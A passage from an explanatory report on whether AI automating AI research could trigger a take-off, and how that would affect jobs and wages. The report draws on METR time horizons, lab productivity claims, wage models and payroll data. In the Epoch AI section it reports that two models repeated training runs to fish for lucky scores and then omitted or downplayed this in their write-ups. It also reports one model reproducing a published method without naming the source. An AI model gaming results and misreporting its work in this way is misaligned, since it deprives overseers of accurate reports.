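Eth and Davidson suggest possible ways around both the cost of experiments and the months that training takes. For example, a laboratory might test ideas on small models or improve an existing system instead of starting again. However, methods that work on a small model can fail on a large one. Forethought presents its own analysis of the objection as a rough research note in which it has less confidence than usual. Similar caution seems right for the whole dispute, because the facts that would settle it, such as how much a laboratory's output falls when its researchers get fewer chips, are mostly company secrets.

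### Data and energy

The Government Office for Science reports that the training data of leading language models has grown 2.7-fold a year, and that public text written by people may run out before 2030. In its middle trajectory, AI automates much of AI research, but returns diminish because computing power and high-quality data increasingly limit progress.

Forethought argues that a shortage of data would not stop the feedback loop. Better software, by definition, gets the same capability from less computing power and less data, so an AI system that improves learning algorithms also reduces the amount of data needed. This argument is stronger for general text than for specialised skills, because even a more efficient learner needs some examples of what a hospital manager or a chip engineer does, and many of those are privately held or were never written down.

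Energy matters mainly because chips need electricity. Improving the software that runs on a fixed set of chips doesn't increase the electricity they use. But if laboratories need more and more computing power for experiments, progress will depend on how quickly they can build data centres and connect them to a power supply. AI can't speed up construction nearly as easily as it speeds up programming.

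### What METR's time horizons measure

METR's time horizon is the most widely used evidence on the loop's first step, AI doing research work. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long successful attempts take. It then gives an AI agent six attempts at each task and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to how long the task takes people. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time.

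A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of a task, not how long the AI works on it. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The horizon also doesn't mean that the AI does half of every job. When GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours, it always succeeded on about a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also explains that the people timed come to each task without background knowledge, as a new employee or freelancer would. An experienced employee would often be quicker, so the horizon overstates how much of that person's work AI could take over.

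METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated the trend with more and longer tasks. It explains why the British scenarios report could cite a doubling time of seven months alongside time horizons that imply about three months.

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 196 days (old estimates for models before 2023) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
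| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The seven-month doubling time is an average since 2019, which includes years when AI improved more slowly. Both horizons in the British report, for March 2024 and February 2026, fall in the recent, faster period, for which METR finds a doubling time of just under three months. The new tasks explain a smaller part of the difference. They lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, so the estimated growth between them is faster.

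The February 2026 figure of 12 hours is for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, it was double that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. The trend is fast even without this jump, since a line from 4 minutes in March 2024 to GPT-5.2's six hours in December 2025 gives a doubling every 3.2 months.

Both British figures are correct for their own periods, and the office should have said which period it meant. The recent rate better describes 2024 to 2026. It is less clearly the better guide to 2030, because it rests on only a few models and some of the speed may have come from a one-off shift of spending into reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The feedback loop would produce a steeper trend, but so would other causes.

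The horizons are less certain than the trend. METR timed people on only five of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the human times for the rest. In a note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) calculated that reasonable alternative curves would lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis, found that doubling times changed by less than 10% under every variation tried, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

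By May 2026 the best models had become too capable for the test, and METR warned that it could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. In November it published a new set of longer, more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks in this set that take a person about a working week, and horizons are still growing exponentially, doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

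AI appears to handle much shorter tasks in the laboratories' own work than METR's chart suggests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from the chart with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also reports that the gap widened between June and October. METR did not measure these extrapolated horizons itself, and the tasks differ, but a factor of 30 is too large to put down to noise. The likely reason is that METR's tasks come with clear instructions and an automatic way of marking the answer, which most research lacks.

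### Tests of AI as a researcher

Companies train AI most easily on work that a computer can check. Reinforcement learning has driven rapid gains in coding and mathematics because software can check whether a program runs or a proof is valid. It is much harder to apply to decisions such as which research direction to pursue, because the results may take a year to arrive and may still be ambiguous.

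The research group Epoch AI designed a test that includes such decisions. It asked two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to invent a new method for the later stages of training a language model (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Each had 3,000 hours on AI chips and no internet access. Epoch compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Human researchers had recently published that method, and neither model had seen their paper.

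Fable 5's method brought no improvement. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. When Epoch compared Sol's method with the human one at similar running times and excluded gains that came from breaking the rules, the figure fell to 15%, and Sol seems to have achieved even that by reusing existing techniques.

Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored well by chance, and their working notes show that they knew this would inflate the result. Fable 5 described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only briefly in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its write-up altogether. Such behaviour makes the results harder to trust, and it could also slow the loop, because if a person has to check every result, human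 attention limits how much AI research a laboratory can use.

Epoch then tried newer models whose training data probably included the paper. GPT-6 Astra did best, with a partial copy of the published method that didn't mention the source. Claude Fable 5.1 began to copy the method but stopped after some bad results. Neither matched the original. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas, as well as having them, is still a bottleneck.

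One discovery supports only limited conclusions. Epoch chose a method that had worked, and most human teams with the same budget would probably not have found anything as good either. Owen and Bye also stress that progress has been exceptionally fast and that models from a year earlier would have done far worse.

A second test used research questions whose answers nobody had published. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, argue that the usual benchmarks cover only narrow work that is easy to verify. They took the central questions of two unpublished conference papers, gave AI agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power, and had the papers' authors grade the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both results. Two papers are a very small sample, and graders who have already answered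 a question may prefer their own approach. Still, the agents showed the same pattern Epoch found, of good engineering but poor research judgement.

METR's November tasks support the same conclusion. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

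Weak judgement limits how much AI can speed up research, even if everything else is fast. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, nine for engineering and one for deciding what to try and what the results mean. If AI does the engineering ten times faster, the project takes 1.9 weeks, a little over five times faster. Even if the engineering took no time, the project would still take a week, so the speed-up could never exceed ten times. For this reason, the Government Office for Science expects decisions to become the slowest step in highly automated laboratories unless AI masters work that is hard to verify. Epoch AI has begun to track how far current AI automates AI research by dividing the research into more than sixty tasks and rating each from 0 to 5.

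### What the laboratories report

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that in the second quarter of 2026, the company's typical engineer added eight times as much code per day to its products and tools as in 2024, and that Claude wrote most of this code. Anthropic says the figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity because it counts lines of code regardless of quality.

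Asking staff how much faster AI makes them work is also unreliable. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied on a staff survey and found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of its small sample, the way its questions were framed, and people's poor ability to estimate their own speed-up. Timing the work has also become difficult. METR (2026) notes that many developers now run several AI agents on different tasks at once, so the time one task takes is no longer a good measure of their output.

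The best evidence so far comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave METR's staff access to internal data and interviews. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the central estimate is that Anthropic's AI capabilities are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's own research work probably caused most of the acceleration, and it found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

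Outsiders can check only part of this, because the published case rests largely on unreleased Anthropic models and an internal version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. Mowshowitz concedes that, using public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once in early 2026 without any change in its underlying rate. METR discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The missing material includes the analysis of bottlenecks, which is needed to settle the dispute over computing power.

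Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the overall pace of progress requires a much larger speed-up of researchers' work. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version. Capability depends on software and on the computing power used for training. If the two had contributed equally before and only software sped up, software would have to improve three times as fast to double overall progress. She allows for two to three times. Software progress in turn depends on labour and on computing power for experiments. Under the square-root formula, speeding up software progress two to three times requires speeding up labour four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as the laboratory uses up the easy ones, so she puts the necessary speed-up of labour at around ten times after some months at the faster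 pace.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to the formula's figure of ten. The match deserves less weight than she gives it, given what METR had said about such self-reports in May and how much the figure of ten depends on the formula. If experiments need less computing power than she assumes, a smaller speed-up of labour would be enough. A tenfold speed-up would also mean that people's remaining work takes no more than a tenth of the time the whole job used to take, which is hard to reconcile with the weak judgement that Epoch and Kirgis and colleagues found. Both could be true if Anthropic's unreleased models are much better than public ones, or if its researchers make the important choices quickly and leave the rest to AI. AI can speed up a laboratory's work without being able to do a whole project alone.

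Companies also give different accounts of how close they are to a large AI-driven speed-up in research. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. Google DeepMind's documentation for Gemini 4 Argon lists its own thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research as not reached, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. Both companies could be right, because they define their thresholds differently.

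Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. One year at double speed isn't enough to tell whether it will compound. In the growth model, if λ−β = 0.2, the pace would double again over the next five doublings of software. If λ−β = −0.2, it would halve over the same five doublings, returning Anthropic to its old rate.

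## How rapid AI progress would reach jobs and wages

However quickly AI improves, it affects employment only through what employers do with it. Even if AI can do many of a payroll clerk's tasks, she loses her job to it only if it is cheaper than she is and her employer reorganises the office around it and then cuts her post. A take-off makes AI more capable, but economists disagree about how quickly these other steps would follow.

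### From a capable system to a lost job

Tests of AI on professional work give very different results depending on how much of a job they cover. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) describes two. OpenAI's GDPval consists of well-defined tasks from 44 occupations, and the tasks take professionals seven hours on average. In March 2026, expert judges rated GPT-5.4's work as good as or better than a professional's 83% of the time. The Remote Labor Index consists of complete freelance projects that can take several days, and in the same month the best system completed only about 4% of them to a professional standard. AI has improved quickly since then, so both figures are probably out of date.

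An AI system that can do a task may still do it unreliably. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), points out that if a system with 70% accuracy always succeeds on the same 70% of tasks, an employer can safely hand those over, but if it fails unpredictably on any task three times in ten, the employer can't safely hand over any. His team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years, and found that accuracy rose sharply but reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points.

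Unreliable work is expensive because someone has to check it and fix the mistakes. Suppose an employee does a task for £30. An AI system does it for £2, and checking the result costs £10. After checking, one result in twenty still contains a mistake that the employee would not have made, and fixing it costs £400. The average cost of using AI is 2 + 10 + 0.05 × 400 = £32, so the employer keeps the employee. Even if the AI system were free, the average would be £30, the same as the employee's cost. If the system still cost £2 but only one result in a hundred contained such a mistake, the average would fall to £16. A modest gain in reliability could therefore lead many employers to switch to AI at once, even if AI had been improving gradually for years.

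Reorganising the work usually takes longest. A company's data may be spread over dozens of old systems, and much of what its staff know is not written down. In medicine, law and finance, licensing rules also restrict what AI may do, and it is often unclear who pays when it makes a mistake. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares this with the arrival of electricity in factories. Owners at first only replaced their steam engines with electric motors, and gained little. The large gains came about 40 years later, after they had redesigned their buildings around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers.

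New companies can skip some of this because they have nothing to reorganise. Tawil reports an experiment in which researchers randomly chose some start-ups for training in the uses of AI. Those start-ups went on to earn 1.9 times as much revenue as the others. Still, a start-up has to win customers from established firms before it can displace their workers.

Once AI is in place, it may replace people or assist them. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work. The rest was deciding what to build, and testing, delivering and taking responsibility for the result. Even if coding took no time, a project would still need about two-thirds of the hours. Some tasks are also hard to separate from each other. A financial manager could leave the spreadsheets to AI, but might still want an analyst who can explain the assumptions and argue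 about the investment.

### Why pace matters

Every month some workers lose their jobs and some unemployed people find one. Let s be the share of workers who lose their jobs in a month, and f the share of unemployed people who find work. Unemployment, u, settles at the level where the two flows are equal:

s × (1 − u) = f × u, so u = s ÷ (s + f)

The numbers below are illustrative. Unemployment starts at 4%, and AI then displaces 12% of workers, either over ten years (0.1% a month) or over two (0.5% a month).

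| | Monthly job loss (s) | Monthly job-finding (f) | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No displacement by AI | 1.0% | 24% | 4.0% |
| 12% displaced over ten years | 1.1% | 24% | 4.4% |
| 12% displaced over two years | 1.5% | 24% | 5.9% |
| 12% displaced over two years, job-finding halves | 1.5% | 12% | 11.1% |
| No displacement by AI, job-finding halves | 1.0% | 12% | 7.7% |

If the same number of people lost their jobs over two years instead of ten, the unemployment rate would rise by almost two percentage points, while the slower change would be hard to notice in the figures. The faster change would probably also make work harder to find. Thousands of payroll clerks would compete for the same openings in the same year, and growing industries need time to create jobs, just as applicants need time to train.

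In this example, slower job-finding raises unemployment more than the extra job losses do. On its own, it raises the rate from 4% to 7.7%. Employers could cause this without dismissing anyone, by not replacing people who leave. The payroll clerk would keep her job, but her office would not hire the school-leaver who would otherwise have joined it.

Jobs can disappear suddenly even when AI improves steadily. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* (2026) cites research suggesting that up to 90% of job losses from automation occur in the first year of recessions. A likely reason is that firms put off disruptive changes while business is good. If 90% of the 12% lost their jobs in one such year, and the rate at which unemployed people found work halved, unemployment would rise towards 14%.

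### Lasting losses for displaced workers

Workers who lose their jobs can earn less for years, even after they find new ones. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan's *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993) followed long-serving workers in Pennsylvania who left struggling firms. Years later, they earned about 25% less than they would have if they had kept their jobs. Losses were large even for people who found work at similar firms, probably because much of what they knew was useful only to their old employer.

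Laid-off workers tend to lose more when unemployment is high. Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, estimated how much American men lost in earnings over the decades after a mass layoff. The loss was worth 1.4 years of their previous earnings if national unemployment was below 6% at the time, and 2.8 years if it was above 8%. In the illustrative table, if displacement happens over two years, unemployment stays just below 6% when people find work as easily as before, and goes well above 8% when they don't. A rapid change could therefore cost each displaced worker about twice as much as a slow one, as well as leaving more people out of work at once.

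The "China shock", the surge of Chinese exports that began in the 1990s, had similar effects on whole regions. *The China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2016) found that in the American areas most exposed to these exports, wages and labor-force participation stayed low, and unemployment stayed high, for at least a decade. Economists had expected workers to move to other places and industries much more easily. Tawil notes that telephone operators who lost their jobs to automatic exchanges in the 1930s also struggled to find new ones.

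Many of these workers had spent years with one employer or lived in a town that depended on one industry. Office workers in large cities have more employers to choose from, so losing a job to AI might hurt them less. But a take-off would affect many occupations at once. A factory worker who lost his job to imports could try to move into office work, but in a take-off that work would be disappearing too.

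### Tasks lost and tasks created

Unemployment depends on how much new work appears, as well as how fast old jobs disappear. The unemployment formula assumes that there is eventually a job for everyone who wants one, but in the Government Office for Science's Take-Off scenario, only half of displaced workers find new work. If half of the 12% displaced in the example never found new work, 6% of the workforce would end up permanently unemployed or stop looking, whether the displacement took two years or ten.

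In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) treat production as a list of tasks, some done by people and some by machines. Automation moves tasks from people to machines, which reduces the demand for labour (the displacement effect). It also lowers costs, which leaves people with more money to spend and so increases demand for the tasks they still do. New technology also creates new tasks for people (the reinstatement effect).

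In this framework, mediocre automation can be worse for workers than excellent automation. Tawil gives the example of a shop that replaces four cashiers with four self-service checkouts and one attendant. Three jobs disappear, but the checkouts save so little money that they hardly raise spending on anything else. A machine that made groceries much cheaper would displace the same three people, but it would also leave customers with more money to spend on other things.

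The economy does not automatically create enough new tasks to replace those that are automated. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that American employment had grown more slowly over the previous three decades because automation had displaced workers faster, especially in manufacturing, while the creation of new tasks for workers had slowed and productivity had grown more slowly. New professions also take a long time to add jobs. Tawil cites the finding that 60% of jobs in 2018 were in professions that did not exist in 1940, which means that new professions gained less than one percentage point of employment a year over those 78 years. Displacing 12% of workers in two years would remove six points a year. New tasks within existing professions would make up part of the difference, but the size of that part is unknown.

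### Wages on the way to AGI

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, doubt that new tasks could protect workers from an AI that can do everything people do. They divide work into very small units, such as recalling a theory or noticing that a student looks confused. In their view, a new job only combines existing units in a new way. Prompt engineering, for example, consists of deciding what one wants, writing it down, reading the answer and judging whether to try again. Once AI can do all the units, it can do the new jobs too.

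In their model, AI masters the units in order of complexity. Let Φ be the share that machines can do, K the amount of capital (machines, including chips), L the amount of labour and A the general level of productivity. Every unit is needed, and plenty of one makes up only partly for a shortage of another. With the values that Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, output is

Y = A ÷ [Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²/L]

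as long as labour is scarce, which means until Φ reaches K ÷ (K + L). Beyond that point a worker and a machine are interchangeable, output is A × (K + L), and the wage is simply A. Before it, the wage is the extra output from one more worker. Their simulations start with Φ at about 61% and 4.6 units of capital per unit of labour. The formula then gives the following wages, with 100 standing for the wage when machines can do 60% of tasks:

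| Share of tasks that machines can do | Wage with the starting capital | Wage with twice the capital |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 82 | 90 |
| 60% | 100 | 143 |
| 70% | 83 | 156 |
| 80% | 44 | 118 |
| 90% | 35 | 37 |
| 100% | 35 | 35 |

Wages rise at first because machines increase output while people are still needed for the remaining tasks. Wages later fall because too many people crowd into the few tasks left. More capital delays the fall and raises the peak, which is why Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation and investment. Once every task is automated, wages stay at A however much capital there is.

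The four simulations differ in how fast machines take over tasks and whether any hard ones remain. If machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks a year, wages and output both grow indefinitely, with output rising by about 2% a year. If full automation takes 20 years, wages rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up. If it takes five years, they collapse after about three. Fast automation can also mean years of low pay even if people never run out of useful work. In the fourth simulation, machines quickly take over a large share of tasks but a long tail of difficult ones remains. Wages still collapse, then begin to recover around the ninth year, when investment has caught up.

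Everyone in the model has a job at whatever wage employers will pay. In a real economy with minimum wages, contracts and unemployment benefits, much of the fall in wages would appear as job losses instead. Korinek and Suh also assume that firms use machines for a task as soon as doing so is possible and profitable, so their simulations leave out most of the delays between a new AI capability and its effect on jobs. Their timings are best read as the minimum time the fall in wages would take.

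They also show that the outcome depends partly on what society chooses. If it reserves enough jobs for people, such as judges and priests, labour can stay scarce and wages can keep rising even when machines could do everything. Slowing automation can also raise wages, but society gives up a growing share of output.

### Wages after AGI

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) considers an economy in which AI can do every kind of work and computing power keeps growing. The economy can't keep growing without more of what the paper calls bottleneck work, which likely includes producing energy, growing food and delivering goods. Growth can continue without any increase in supplementary work, which Restrepo suggests may include hospitality, crafts and literature. In this economy, AI eventually does all kinds of bottleneck work, because otherwise the fixed number of people would limit growth. People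 may keep doing some supplementary work because the computing power needed to replace them is more useful elsewhere.

People could still earn a living, but the cost of computing would limit their pay. If £8 of computing power can reproduce an hour of an electrician's work, no employer will pay more than £8 for that hour. The same limit applies to people whose work AI never takes over, because employers would automate that work if wages rose above the cost of the computing needed to do it. Output would grow with the supply of chips while wages stayed flat, so workers' share of national income would shrink towards zero.

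Restrepo nevertheless concludes that total wages would be higher than before AGI. He argues that workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to produce, so the AI economy would have to pay them at least as much to keep them. His conclusion differs from Korinek and Suh's because the two comparisons use different baselines. Restrepo's economy before AGI has only labour, with no computing power or other capital. In Korinek and Suh's model, the wage after full automation is also exactly what people would earn without machines, but workers lose the large premium they earn today from being scarce relative to capital. To pay today's wages, a zone without AI would need its own factories, land and energy, and it would have to outbid the AI economy for them. Restrepo acknowledges that his argument fails if production needs other scarce resources, although he expects AI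 to increase the supply of many of them.

How smoothly wages adjust depends on what limits automation. If chips are scarce, firms automate a task only when they have enough computing power to make it worthwhile, and people move to other tasks gradually. If chips are plentiful but firms don't yet know how to automate a task, they automate it as soon as someone works out how. Jobs in that task then disappear at once, and workers who have no other task to move to take a sudden pay cut. A take-off in AI research that outpaced the supply of chips would therefore give workers some protection, because firms would not have enough computing power to run the new systems everywhere.

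### The case for a slow effect on jobs

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will change the economy over decades, even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast. They call AI a "normal technology", meaning one like electricity, which transformed the world but gave people time to adapt. A laboratory breakthrough speeds up only the first of the four stages they distinguish, the improvement of AI methods. Companies must also build products with those methods, people must decide to use the products, and organisations, laws and habits must change to make that use productive.

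The evidence for slow adoption is strongest where mistakes are dangerous. Most systems that predict crime or insurance risks still use decades-old statistical techniques because institutions can test and understand them. A more complex tool for detecting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because each round of learning had to happen safely on real roads. Even where AI is harmless and cheap, people may use it much less than headlines suggest. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but its use took up at most 3.5% of working hours.

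Narayanan and Kapoor also expect that when machines take over a task and make it cheap, people will turn to tasks that are still valuable. In their view, more and more jobs would consist of telling AI what to do, checking it and keeping it under control, much as a crane operator directs a machine that does the lifting.

Lower prices can increase the amount of work. If AI doubles what each worker produces, competition halves the price, and customers then buy twice as much, employment stays the same. More generally, if output per worker rises by a factor of p and the price falls by the same factor, employment changes by a factor of p^(e−1), where e is the price elasticity of demand, a measure of how strongly sales respond to price. With p = 2, employment falls by 29% if e is 0.5 and rises by 41% if e is 1.5.

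Farming is the standard example of weak demand. People eat only so much, so farm employment collapsed as productivity grew. Narayanan gives examples where employment grew or held steady. Cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and employed more tellers. There are more radiologists now than in 2016, when the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would soon replace them. Employment of translators has stayed roughly stable, although AI has translated almost as well as people for nearly a decade. Tawil also cites a study in which Finnish firms that adopted industrial automation increased their employment by 23%, although job losses at their competitors may have offset some of that growth.

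People may also prefer to deal with other people. As AI makes some goods cheaper, customers could spend what they save on therapists, personal trainers, restaurants and handmade things. Tawil describes this as a common expectation among those who think AI will create more jobs than it destroys.

Oxford Economics' *Dystopian AI scenarios rely on dubious labour assumptions* (2026) argues that mass unemployment is improbable because AI would have to both produce huge productivity gains and replace workers more than it helped them. So far there is plenty of evidence of AI helping people do their jobs better. If AI did reduce inflation and leave many people out of work, central banks would probably cut interest rates and governments would probably spend more or tax less, which would support employment.

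Planners can check the condition about productivity. If 12% fewer people produce the same output, output per worker rises by about 14% (1 ÷ 0.88 ≈ 1.14). Over ten years that is 1.3% a year, which could be mistaken for ordinary growth, but over two years it is 6.6% a year, several times what rich countries normally achieve. If workers were displaced rapidly without such a jump, output would be growing very little or falling, which would be as much a sign of recession as of AI.

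### How well it holds in a take-off

The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that Narayanan and Kapoor infer too much from slow adoption, because a change can arrive gradually, at least at first, and still be unlike any earlier one. Electricity spread slowly, but it could not do the work of the engineers who redesigned factories to use it. AI could help with its own adoption by connecting old software, reading badly organised files and training staff. This would shorten delays caused by a shortage of skilled people, but it would do much less to shorten those caused by licensing, legal liability, clinical trials or public distrust.

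Narayanan accepts that a discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself, could make the future unlike the past. He still expects no sudden loss of jobs, partly because AI remains much better at tasks with checkable answers than at those that require judgement. The tests of AI's research ability by Epoch AI and by Kirgis and colleagues support his view of current systems. But AI in the Take-Off scenario outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, including deciding what to build and checking the result. If that happened, AI could also do the parts of an office job that he expects to grow, and the remaining obstacles to using it would be mostly legal and organisational.

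The argument that lower prices protect jobs by raising demand has a similar limit. Cheaper translation creates work for translators only while they still do part of it. If AI did all of it, greater demand would require more computer chips but no additional translators. The historical examples involve partial automation, and even in those cases the jobs didn't always last. In the United States, bank teller jobs survived the introduction of cash machines but have since declined as customers moved to online banking.

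Restrepo is sceptical about the "human touch". He doubts that many people would insist on a human therapist if an AI one matched the best in the world, knew the patient perfectly and was available at any hour. This is persuasive for services that people buy for their results, such as medical diagnosis, but less so when the person providing the service is part of what the customer is paying for. Computers have beaten the best chess players for decades, yet people still watch human championships. It is uncertain how many jobs this kind of demand could support. Their pay is also uncertain, because displaced office workers would be competing for them.

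Lower interest rates and higher public spending raise demand for goods and services, so they would help a great deal if people were out of work because customers had stopped spending. They would help less if employers could meet the extra demand more cheaply with AI, or if the new jobs were in construction and the people looking for work were accountants.

AI Frontiers suggests that the two sides may be describing successive phases. At first, AI would eliminate jobs in some occupations and create work elsewhere, as earlier waves of automation did. It would reduce the overall need for human labour only later. That fits Korinek and Suh's curve, on which wages rise before they fall, and it means that several good years for workers would be weak evidence against a later collapse. It fits the Take-Off scenario less well, because most firms in that scenario start automating remote jobs in the same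 year that AI overtakes experts. Even if AI did much of the reorganising, a transition that took factories 40 years would have to be well under way within months, which is far faster than with any earlier technology.

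## What employment data show so far

In the American data, AI has had little visible effect on total employment. The clearest change is that employers have hired fewer young people for the office jobs most exposed to AI. Economists disagree about how much of this is due to AI.

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, a payroll company whose American clients employ more than 26 million workers in total. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed firms that stayed in ADP's records from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, these firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. The researchers ranked occupations into five groups by exposure, using ratings of how many of each job's tasks a language model could take on. They measured how employment had changed since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

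### A gap among the youngest workers

By June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grown by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the two most exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and even in the most exposed group it grew by about 4%.

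An earlier version of the study, from 2025, reported a 13% decline, which many other reports still quote. That figure came from a statistical model that adjusted for events at each firm. The simpler measure showed a gap of 15% in July 2025.

The gap comes from employers hiring fewer young workers. Since 2022, young workers have become less likely to leave or lose their jobs, and that likelihood fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as elsewhere.

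Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's records of what people ask its AI model Claude to do. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where users mostly hand whole tasks to Claude. In occupations where users mostly work with it, employment was flat or rising, especially for older workers. One possible reason young workers fared worse is that AI is better at knowledge that people can write down and teach, which is most of what new graduates offer, than at what people learn on the job.

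Base pay has hardly changed. In Korinek and Suh's model, everyone keeps a job and only wages adjust, but in the payroll data employment has adjusted instead. Employers may be slow to change wages, and the data leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid jobs exposed to AI.

### Interest rates, over-hiring and education

American interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and technology companies cut back at about the same time after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Either change could have hurt young office workers even if AI had no effect. To test such explanations, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the least exposed fifth and adjusted for other differences between them.

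| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth, ages 22 to 25 |
|---|---|
| None | −18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points |
| Remote work | −15 points |
| Share of graduates | −9 points |
| All three | −8 points |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, partly because the occupations they hit hardest, such as construction, have little exposure to AI. The test for this is limited because its measure of sensitivity to interest rates comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, but the gap also kept widening long after rates had peaked. Over-hiring by technology companies also explains little, because the gap is nearly the same without computer occupations and only slightly smaller without technology firms.

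The pandemic boom extended beyond technology. Young workers in exposed occupations gained about 13 percentage points on their peers by the middle of 2020 and have since lost about 30. That fall reversed the boom and left them about 17 points below their pre-pandemic position relative to their peers.

Education is the most serious rival explanation. Adjusting for it halves the gap, and after all three adjustments, the remaining 8-point gap could be due to chance. Disrupted schooling during the pandemic may have made recent graduates less attractive to employers. Alternatively, AI may replace exactly the knowledge graduates bring, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's own effect. The data can barely separate these explanations, because graduates make up no more than 35% of any occupation in the least exposed fifth.

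The ADP sample also has a higher share of large firms and exposed occupations than the country as a whole. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13 points in ADP's data but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The survey's margin of error includes zero. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services but differ for education, health and public administration, where the survey shows exposed young workers doing much better than others. Recent changes to the survey's population weights account for part of the difference.

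The finding is therefore fairly solid for white-collar industries and doubtful for the economy as a whole. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen call their results descriptive and say they cannot yet tell how much of the gap AI caused. AI probably contributed, since interest rates or remote work alone would not easily explain a fall in employment concentrated among young people in automated work.

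### Studies that find no effect

The UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (January 2026) summarises two studies that found no effect. Researchers at Yale's Budget Lab examined 33 months of American data and found that the mix of occupations was changing no faster than in earlier technological transitions. Humlum and Vestergaard, using detailed Danish records, found that AI had no measurable effect on workers' earnings or hours, even among people who used it intensively every day.

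The Yale result concerns the whole workforce, so it is compatible with the payroll study. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups of occupations in 2022. Even if AI caused the entire gap of 21 percentage points between the groups, the missing jobs would be less than 1.2% of the sample's employment (0.10 × 0.57 × 0.21) over three and a half years, a loss that ordinary growth easily hides.

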